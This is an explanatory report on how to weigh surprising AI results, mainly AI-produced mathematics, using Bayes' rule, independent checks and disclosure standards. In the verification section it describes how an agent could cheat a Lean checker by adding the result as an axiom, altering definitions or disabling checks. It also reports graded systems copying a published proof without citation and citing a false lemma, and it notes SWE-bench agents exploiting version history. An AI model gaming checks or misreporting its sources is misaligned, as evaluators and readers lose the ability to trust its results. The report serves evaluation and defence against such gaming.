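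Bloom has reached a similar view of most of AI's early successes. He and Adamczewski write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the solved problems had been forgotten, and that their solutions slightly modified well-known techniques. They make an exception for three famous problems on which mathematicians had published many papers and partial results. One is the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

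### What announcements leave out

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled tests. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that researchers seldom give different models the same problems, so nobody knows which model was the first that could have solved them.

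OpenAI's announcements show how these gaps make a result hard to judge. In August 2026, the company published solutions to ten problems. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's statement that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of tokens in total, and that humans then prepared the manuscripts with the model. Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the limit for each problem, which would allow a total ten times as high, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

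Human selection can also contribute to the result. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* covers the company's answers to an informal challenge in February 2026. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that people had picked some answers as the best of a few attempts, and that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation would require.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems and disclosed more than it had before. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases, so full solutions came to about 6% of the problems tried. That is a remarkable rate for open research problems, but it can't be calculated from the number of results alone.

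OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time per result, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. The average excludes failed attempts, and if each of those took as long, the cost per result would be about 11 times higher.

Humans seem to have given little guidance in most cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't check this for the rest.

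### What a computer-checked proof settles

Formal proof checking removes most doubts about whether a proof is correct. The author writes the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Persuasive writing can lead a human or AI grader to accept a wrong proof, but it has no effect on the kernel's check.

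An agent might still try to get around the kernel by assuming the result as an extra axiom, proving a similar but easier statement, changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or switching off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used Comparator, a checker designed to catch cheating. Comparator takes the conjecture from a trusted copy, requires the submission to prove exactly that statement from the standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in a separate environment.

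None of this shows that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean's whole numbers stop at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement "(a − b) + b = a for all whole numbers a and b" is therefore false in Lean, where (2 − 3) + 3 is 3, even though it is true in ordinary arithmetic. A model could validly disprove it in Lean without discovering anything about ordinary subtraction.

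Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements covered seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously settled four. One of the other three concerned the "density" of a set, which has several definitions. The agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under a second. A third version remained open.

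The same doubt applied to OpenAI's October release. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372 results, but Leech and colleagues reported four days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch is small when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. One of the release's most important results, about the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines to state and uses the definition in Lean's shared library.

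Results without a formal proof can still contain ordinary mistakes. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these results "could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper, and the other two relied on that argument. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level.

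The kernel also does not check whether a proof is original. It accepts copied proofs, proofs that use a new method, and proofs that nobody understands. Tao warns that a major result could soon have a verified proof that nobody can explain. Until somebody can explain a proof, nobody can judge how close it is to earlier work.

### Problems with unpublished solutions

One way to control a test is to use problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The First Proof project collects such problems from researchers' current work. Its first batch, in February 2026, was the informal challenge that OpenAI entered. For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all the tests themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

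The researchers chose ten problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. They first tried several public models on the candidates for up to half an hour and discarded two problems that could be answered quickly from existing papers. None of the models solved any of the ten that remained. Four systems then had 24 hours to attempt the ten problems without human help. About 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and each answer had at least two referees.

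For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable solution, meaning one that needed at most minor revisions. For two others, the best answer needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the last, a problem in metric geometry. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems cost $117, while the harnesses built by university teams cost about $1,000 to $4,800.

The referees' reports are especially useful because they describe how close the answers came to earlier work. Problem 2 resembled one that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already solved in print. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Some followed his paper line by line, including its invented terms and letter labels, but did not cite it. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would have flagged such a submission as plagiarism if it had come from a human.

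By contrast, one system solved problem 5, about equations with random noise, using a method that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. On problem 3, a harness called ProofCouncil proved a family of cases that seemed to be new. It is unlikely to have copied this proof, because it missed the problem's connection to a known conjecture, which would have led it to a published theorem covering further cases.

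Wrong answers could look convincing. Many solutions explained routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one as "standard", or cited papers that did not contain the result they needed. One answer to problem 3 relied on a false lemma that it attributed to the literature, and the referees constructed a counterexample to that lemma. A reader who checked only the detailed parts might have accepted the answer.

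The third batch, in October 2026, used different rules. It allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and deducted points for wrong answers, which gave systems a reason to leave a problem blank. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 and that GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Adding these results to the second batch's would mix two sets of problems and two scoring rules.

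First Proof compares the batches and notes that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than before. With only ten problems in each batch, chance alone could easily produce a difference of two. Better models probably contributed, but the scores are weak evidence of that. It is also hard to tell why ProofCouncil outscored OpenAI's model. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), ProofCouncil used Claude and Gemini models as well as GPT-6 Astra, so its lead may come from the other models, the extra computing or the harness.

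Citations improved but remained poor. The referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

### Sixty-eight open conjectures

First Proof's problems had known solutions, so a system could succeed without doing anything that people had not already done. FrontierMath Erdős uses open problems instead. Bloom picked them from the 652 on the site that were still open in August 2026, choosing those whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a human found it. The selection reflects Bloom's own judgment, and seven of the problems concern the same type of set. The benchmark has 68 conjectures covering 65 problems.

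A model had one attempt to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Comparator checked the proofs, so the test didn't need an answer key, which in the original FrontierMath turned out to contain many errors.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Four other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. The GPT-6 Astra run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

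The testers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all its attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, it resolved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

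Repeated attempts greatly strengthen the evidence of a difference between models, which would be weak if the two successes in 68 had happened only once. GPT-6 Astra disproved conjecture 74 every time it tried. The other four models each tried once and failed. If each could disprove it in 60% of attempts, the chance of all four failing would be under 3%. So the ability to solve this problem reliably is probably new to GPT-6 Astra, although an older model might solve it occasionally.

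The failures are less conclusive. GPT-6 Astra made two to five complete attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time, so GPT-6 Astra may already be able to solve some of these. The proof must also be written in Lean, and a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it can formalise the results that the argument relies on.

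### What was new in the five solutions

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős described it as perhaps his "first serious problem". It asks how small the largest number in a set can be if every selection from the set has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that no fixed fraction works, by building sets from a sequence of matrices. Bloom then found a more natural way to express the argument. The proof gives no indication of how large *n* has to be for the largest number to fall below a given fraction of 2ⁿ.

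The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that any graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, where *k* is at most *n*. For trees with three points, this means that if a graph has more than *n*/2 edges, two of them must share a point.

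GPT-6 Astra listed the graph's points in every possible order and, for each order, counted the later points joined to the first one. If the graph has *m* edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An argument that builds the tree up step by step then shows that, for any tree T with *k* points,

2m(n − 1)! ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!

where C(T) counts cases in which a copy of T appears. If the graph contains no copy, C(T) is zero, and dividing by 2(n − 1)! leaves m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain the tree.

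Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the oldest methods in this field, so the new part is the choice of what to count. That choice looks like a small step, but mathematicians had missed it for more than 60 years. Someone who requires a new method could call this a recombination, but it is a discovery by the more lenient standard.

On problem 126, about the primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers, GPT-6 Astra found three proofs that seem distinct and give bounds of different strength. Even the weakest bound was far better than the one Erdős and Paul Turán published in 1934. A model reproducing a forgotten paper would be unlikely to produce three such different arguments. Problem 571 has the hardest of the five proofs, and Bloom expects it to take time to work out how the proof relates to the substantial existing literature.

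### Conjectures drawn at random

AI's results on famous problems are a poor guide to how it does on everyday ones. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested AI on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers, one per paper. GPT-5.6 Sol tried them first, with access to the web. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unresolved ones, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. A typical attempt cost less than $2.

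The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. New copies of the same models reviewed these and passed 84% of them. No expert checked them, and a model may overlook its own mistakes, so Jenne and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as rates of solved problems.

Many of the counterexamples were very simple. Of those from the first two passes that survived review, the models classed about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning examples that a specialist would try early, and the rest as standard constructions. Some exploited the absence of a condition that the conjecture's authors had probably taken for granted. One model refuted a conjecture with a single-point graph, and another used a one-element group. These answers may be correct for the conjecture as written but useless to its authors. The final pass produced only six counterexamples, but the reviewing model judged that five of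 them required a less obvious choice.

Existing work also accounted for some of the proofs. Nine concerned conjectures that a later paper or a revised version of the original had already settled, though in three of those cases the model gave an independent argument. The failed attempts typically contained five to eight proved statements and read as though a solution were close, but attempts with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next pass.

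The models proposed answers to more than 60% of these conjectures, while the best model resolved 3% of Bloom's selection on its first attempt. Weaker checking explains part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the problems themselves, since authors often publish conjectures that nobody has yet tried hard to settle. A success rate on "open problems" therefore means little without a description of how people chose the problems.

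### Points one unit apart

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was the first AI result on a famous problem that Bloom regards as a watershed. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He expected arrangements like a square grid to be close to the best possible, so that the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than he expected. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

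The construction uses existing tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers, to answer an elementary question in geometry. It is new mainly because it combines the two. The AI probably did not memorise it, because the literature contained no such arrangement and most specialists had expected the conjecture to be true. How much people contributed is less clear, and this announcement is one of those that led Adamczewski and Bloom to complain that human insight may have guided the search to an unknown degree.

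### The Jacobian counterexample

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which are built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can undo the first.

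The counterexample is a rule in three dimensions that meets the condition but can't be undone. It also settles the question in every higher dimension, because the rule can be extended to take extra numbers and leave them unchanged, but it doesn't settle the question in two dimensions.

Anyone with algebra software can confirm the counterexample by calculating the determinant and checking that two different points map to the same point. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The model or Alpöge must therefore have had some way to narrow the search, but we can't tell from the finished formula which of them supplied it.

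### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros all lie in a strip of the plane between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says those in the strip are all on the line at 1/2. Before October 2026, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin sliver along the strip's edges, which narrows toward zero width further up the strip.

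OpenAI's October release contained a 199-page proof, also checked in Lean, that no zeros lie beyond 7/8. By symmetry, none lie below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues think its ideas may not be very original, since its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. They also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. A proof can therefore combine familiar methods and still establish something that experts thought was out of reach. OpenAI did not produce this proof with its usual procedure, so the average of three hours' computing does not indicate how much computing it took.

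Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed both results, along with a shorter version of 76,000 lines that appeared on 25 November.

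The result is beyond what any AI system had done before, and no hidden solution in the literature could plausibly explain it, but it does not show what Claude can do alone. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The direction was partly human, though Claude seems to have done most of the work at the end. To separate their contributions, somebody would need a full record of their exchanges, or would have to give the same model the problem without guidance or access to the finished proof.

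A team of specialists could study 76,000 lines, though 17 million are too many for anyone to read. Their study should show how much of the proof recombines known methods, including those in OpenAI's partial result six weeks earlier, and whether any of its central ideas are new.

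## How much should a surprising result change one's mind?

A computer can settle whether a proof is correct, but most surprising results come with weaker evidence, and testers have to decide how far to believe them. Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. In its odds form, it is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the ability is real) / P(result if it is not)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

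Suppose a model passes a test of an ability that nobody expected it to have. Beforehand, the testers put the chance that it had the ability at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A model with the ability would pass 80% of the time, while one without it would pass 10% of the time for reasons such as luck, a leaked answer or a scoring error. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, and the odds rise to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%.

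Even after a pass, the ability is still more likely to be absent than present. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 50 would be real, and 40 of those would pass. Of the 950 others, 95 would also pass, so only 40 of the 135 claims that pass would be real.

The testers then run a check that real abilities pass 90% of the time and artefacts pass 20% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the ability is real by 4.5.

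| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability that the ability is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The surprising result | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| One check passed | 36 to 19 | 65% |
| A second, independent check passed | 162 to 19 | 90% |

A failure would have been stronger evidence than a pass. Real abilities fail this check 10% of the time and artefacts 80% of the time, so a failure divides the odds by 8. If the model had failed the first check, the probability would have fallen back to 5%.

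### How often a model without the ability would pass

If the testers improved the original test so that every model with the ability passed, the surprising result would raise the probability to 34% rather than 30%. If they instead cut false passes from 10% to 1%, it would rise to 81%.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that convincing AI output is generally weak evidence, because generative models can produce convincing results whether or not those results are genuine. Their example is programs that reconstruct what a person saw from a recording of brain activity. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones. A realistic picture then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. If the test is instead to pick the original image out of 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the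 time, a ratio of 90. If the initial probability that a reconstruction is genuine is 5%, passing the first test would leave it at about 5%, while passing the second would raise it to 83%.

Testers can estimate the rate of false passes by running their whole procedure, including any selection of the best results, on cases where the ability is absent. If they ran five independent versions of the original test, a model without the ability would have a 41% chance of passing at least one. If they then reported only that the model had passed at least one, that report would raise the probability that the model has the ability from 5% to only about 11%.

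### Checks that share a flaw

The second check raises the probability to 90% only if it is independent of the first. If one check rewords the test questions and the other translates them, a model that had trained on close copies of the questions might pass both. If every artefact that passed the first check also passed the second, the probability would stay near 65%. If 60% of them did, the probability would rise to about 74%.

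A check can also share a flaw with the result it is meant to confirm. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis they took part in of a method for reconstructing images from brain activity. The method built its images to match certain numerical features. A test based on the same features picked the right original from a pair about 75% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. But a comparison of the pixels did little better than chance.

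A second check is most useful when it can catch mistakes the first could miss. For example, testers who have already reworded the questions would learn more from reading how the model got its answers than from rewording the questions again.

### Twyman's law

Twyman's law, named after the media researcher Tony Twyman, is the rule of thumb that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, applies it to online experiments, in which a company shows visitors different versions of a web page and compares what they do. Kohavi has seen tens of thousands of such experiments at Microsoft, Airbnb and Amazon. When colleagues presented extreme results, he often invoked the law, and "probably 9 out of 10 times" they found a problem that invalidated the result.

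One of Kohavi's examples is a company that changed a button from "Get started" to "Watch a demo" and reported 75% more clicks. About 22,000 people saw each version, but the company would have needed about 688,000 per version to detect a more typical improvement of 5%. With only 22,000, a true 5% improvement would reach statistical significance just 7.3% of the time, and the measured improvement in those cases would average 23%. The company's site was still showing the old button when Kohavi looked.

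The law follows from Bayes' rule wherever errors are more common than real effects of the same size. Kohavi's *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* describes experiments on Bing, where most changes had almost no effect on how often people came back. The effects had a standard deviation of about 0.25%, so a 2% improvement would be eight standard deviations from the average, and far more likely to be a measurement error than a real effect.

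Kohavi could set a low prior, the probability that an effect is real before seeing the result, because he had thousands of earlier experiments to compare with. In the worked case, nine in ten surprising results would be wrong if the prior were about 1.4%. AI testers rarely have a record that long, and the systems they test change much faster than a search engine's effect on its users.

Evaluators who apply the law only to surprising results also miss errors that produce expected ones. Nobody was surprised when models failed FrontierMath problems, which may help explain why so many mistakes in the benchmark went unnoticed.

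### AI forecasts have often been too low

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress, which is a reason not to set the prior too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

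In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Scores reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The correction of the benchmark accounts for some of the later rise, but AI had beaten the forecast before the correction was announced.

Forecasters did even worse on open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Less than two years later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof that Alpöge had found with Claude of one such problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

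Forecasts for the near future were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

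This record undermines the assumption that AI must lack an ability because forecasters expected it to come later. It does not show that any particular surprising result is real, because AI can improve faster than people expect while many of the most striking announcements are wrong. For example, the speedups Sakana reported for its programs were not real, even though forecasters had underestimated AI.

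People are also too sure of their forecasts. Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. That is a reason to avoid very low and very high priors alike, especially as the prior can matter more than the test:

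| Prior | After the result | After one check | After two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 27% | 62% |
| 5% | 30% | 65% | 90% |
| 20% | 67% | 90% | 98% |

A sceptic who starts at 1% and an enthusiast who starts at 20% will be 60 percentage points apart after the surprising result and 36 points apart after two checks, even if they agree about the quality of the test. Testers could narrow the gap further by counting how many past surprises of the same kind held up, as Kohavi could for online experiments.

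### The cost of each mistake

Belief in an ability does not have to be strong before it is worth acting on. It makes sense to act when

probability > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a company wants to sell a tool that reads contracts, and selling one that doesn't work would do four times as much harm as delaying one that does. The company should wait until the probability that the tool works exceeds 80%, which in the worked case means passing both checks. It also needs to know how often the tool fails, because a real ability may still be too unreliable for customers.

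Researchers can publish a scientific claim earlier, since they can say how uncertain it is. Calling the ability established takes stronger evidence, because others may spend years building on the claim, while waiting for another check usually does little harm. If a false claim would do 19 times as much harm as a delay, the ability should be at least 95% likely to be real before researchers call it established, and even two passed checks are not enough.

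Missing a dangerous ability may be much worse than raising a false alarm. If overlooking a model's ability to help with an attack would be nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, then safeguards are justified once the probability that the model has the ability reaches 10%. The first result, at 30%, is already above that threshold. Several developers reasoned in a similar way when they added safeguards to new models in 2025.

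The standard of proof also depends on what testers are trying to show. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a few confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety investigation. If agents rarely delete databases, people can easily check each suspected case by hand, so the search should aim to miss as few cases as possible. Testers need to be more careful about false alarms when they make claims about what causes agents to succeed.

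However, if developers acted whenever the probability was 30%, about seven in ten of their alarms would be false. Permanent restrictions on that basis would be expensive, and people might stop taking warnings seriously. Early measures should therefore be easy to reverse, such as limiting who can use the model while testers run further checks. In the worked case, if the ability did not appear in a further check, its probability would fall to 5%, below the 10% threshold, and the developer could lift the restrictions. Before relying on that result, testers should make sure they tried hard enough to elicit the ability.

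### Which checks to run first

The order of independent checks affects the cost but not the final probability. Suppose two checks are equally informative, and one costs $100 and the other $10,000. After the surprising result, the model has about a 41% chance of passing whichever comes first. If the testers stop after a failure, the average total cost is about $4,200 when the cheap check comes first and about $10,000 when the expensive one does.

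A sensible order for most surprising results is:

1. Read the transcripts. They already exist, and a few hours' reading may reveal that the model copied the answer or that the scorer made a mistake.
2. Run a negative control. This usually takes one more run of a modified test and can expose a flaw that nobody has thought of. Web companies do something similar with A/A tests, which compare two identical pages and should find no difference.
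3. Repeat the test with new random seeds. This costs about as much as the original test each time, but rules out only luck in the model's answers.
4. Test fresh items. Writing good ones can take experts days or weeks, but neither a lucky set of questions nor memorised answers should carry over to them.
5. Search for precedent. A thorough search takes specialist knowledge, and it mainly shows how new the success is.
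6. Test earlier models in the same harness. If they succeed as well, the ability is probably real but old. The cost grows with the number of models, and developers may have withdrawn some of them.
7. Ask outsiders to replicate the result. This is usually slowest, but outsiders are less likely to repeat the original team's mistakes.

The order of the checks should change when a later one takes unusually little effort or when one explanation is especially likely. For the ten Erdős problems that Weil announced as solved, a literature search would have been the best first check.

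Reading transcripts comes first because it takes little effort and can reveal errors that make a score too high or too low. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses it as a quality check before interpreting the results. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than paying for extra runs.

They tried it on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent must help simulated airline customers while following company policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and especially ones that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. In 25 of the 50 tasks, they found errors or ambiguities, such as an official answer that broke the airline's rules. Removing those tasks raised the share that a model could be expected to solve five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. Some of that rise is unsurprising,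 since low success rates helped them find the faulty tasks, but they also checked each one by hand.

CAISI advises testers who use an AI reviewer for this work to give it the intended solution, which made CAISI's own reviewers better at recognising shortcuts. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see the cases a reviewer missed.

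### What to disclose

Readers can apply Bayes' rule to a surprising result only if they know how the testers got it. A report should therefore include:

- the exact ability claimed, and whether it is new to the record, the model or the world
- the model version, prompts, tools, budget and harness
- the number of models, tests and attempts, including failures and abandoned settings
- any human help, and how people chose the problems and the answers
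- what the testers expected, and whether they wrote it down beforehand
- the closest precedent they found, and where they looked
- the result of every check, with an estimate of how often an artefact would pass it
- the margin of error, and any financial interest in the result

Published standards cover much of this list. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends disclosing at least the purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest.

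*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes further on record-keeping. The network, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and the United States, asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record which settings they tried and discarded. It also asks them to develop their prompts on questions that don't count toward the final score, because tuning prompts on the test itself can inflate the score. The network considers it best practice to draft the report before testing begins, which would also record what the testers expected.

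Its guide does not cover how to interpret results or how far to believe them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions and misjudge uncertainty. In January 2026 NIST also released draft guidance on running benchmarks and reporting the results, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Researchers at Princeton University responded that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a goal in its own right.

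Sharing transcripts lets outsiders find errors that the testers missed. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench, where agents could sometimes find the real fix in a project's version history. The benchmark's public leaderboard included logs, so people could work out how much this loophole had affected earlier scores.

Some details, such as a working method for an attack, are too dangerous to publish, and publishing all the test questions would spoil them for testing later models. ISED suggests sharing such material only with developers, governments or other trusted bodies, and giving the public a general description. Readers who can't see the evidence have to judge how carefully somebody else checked it, so the report should say who checked it.
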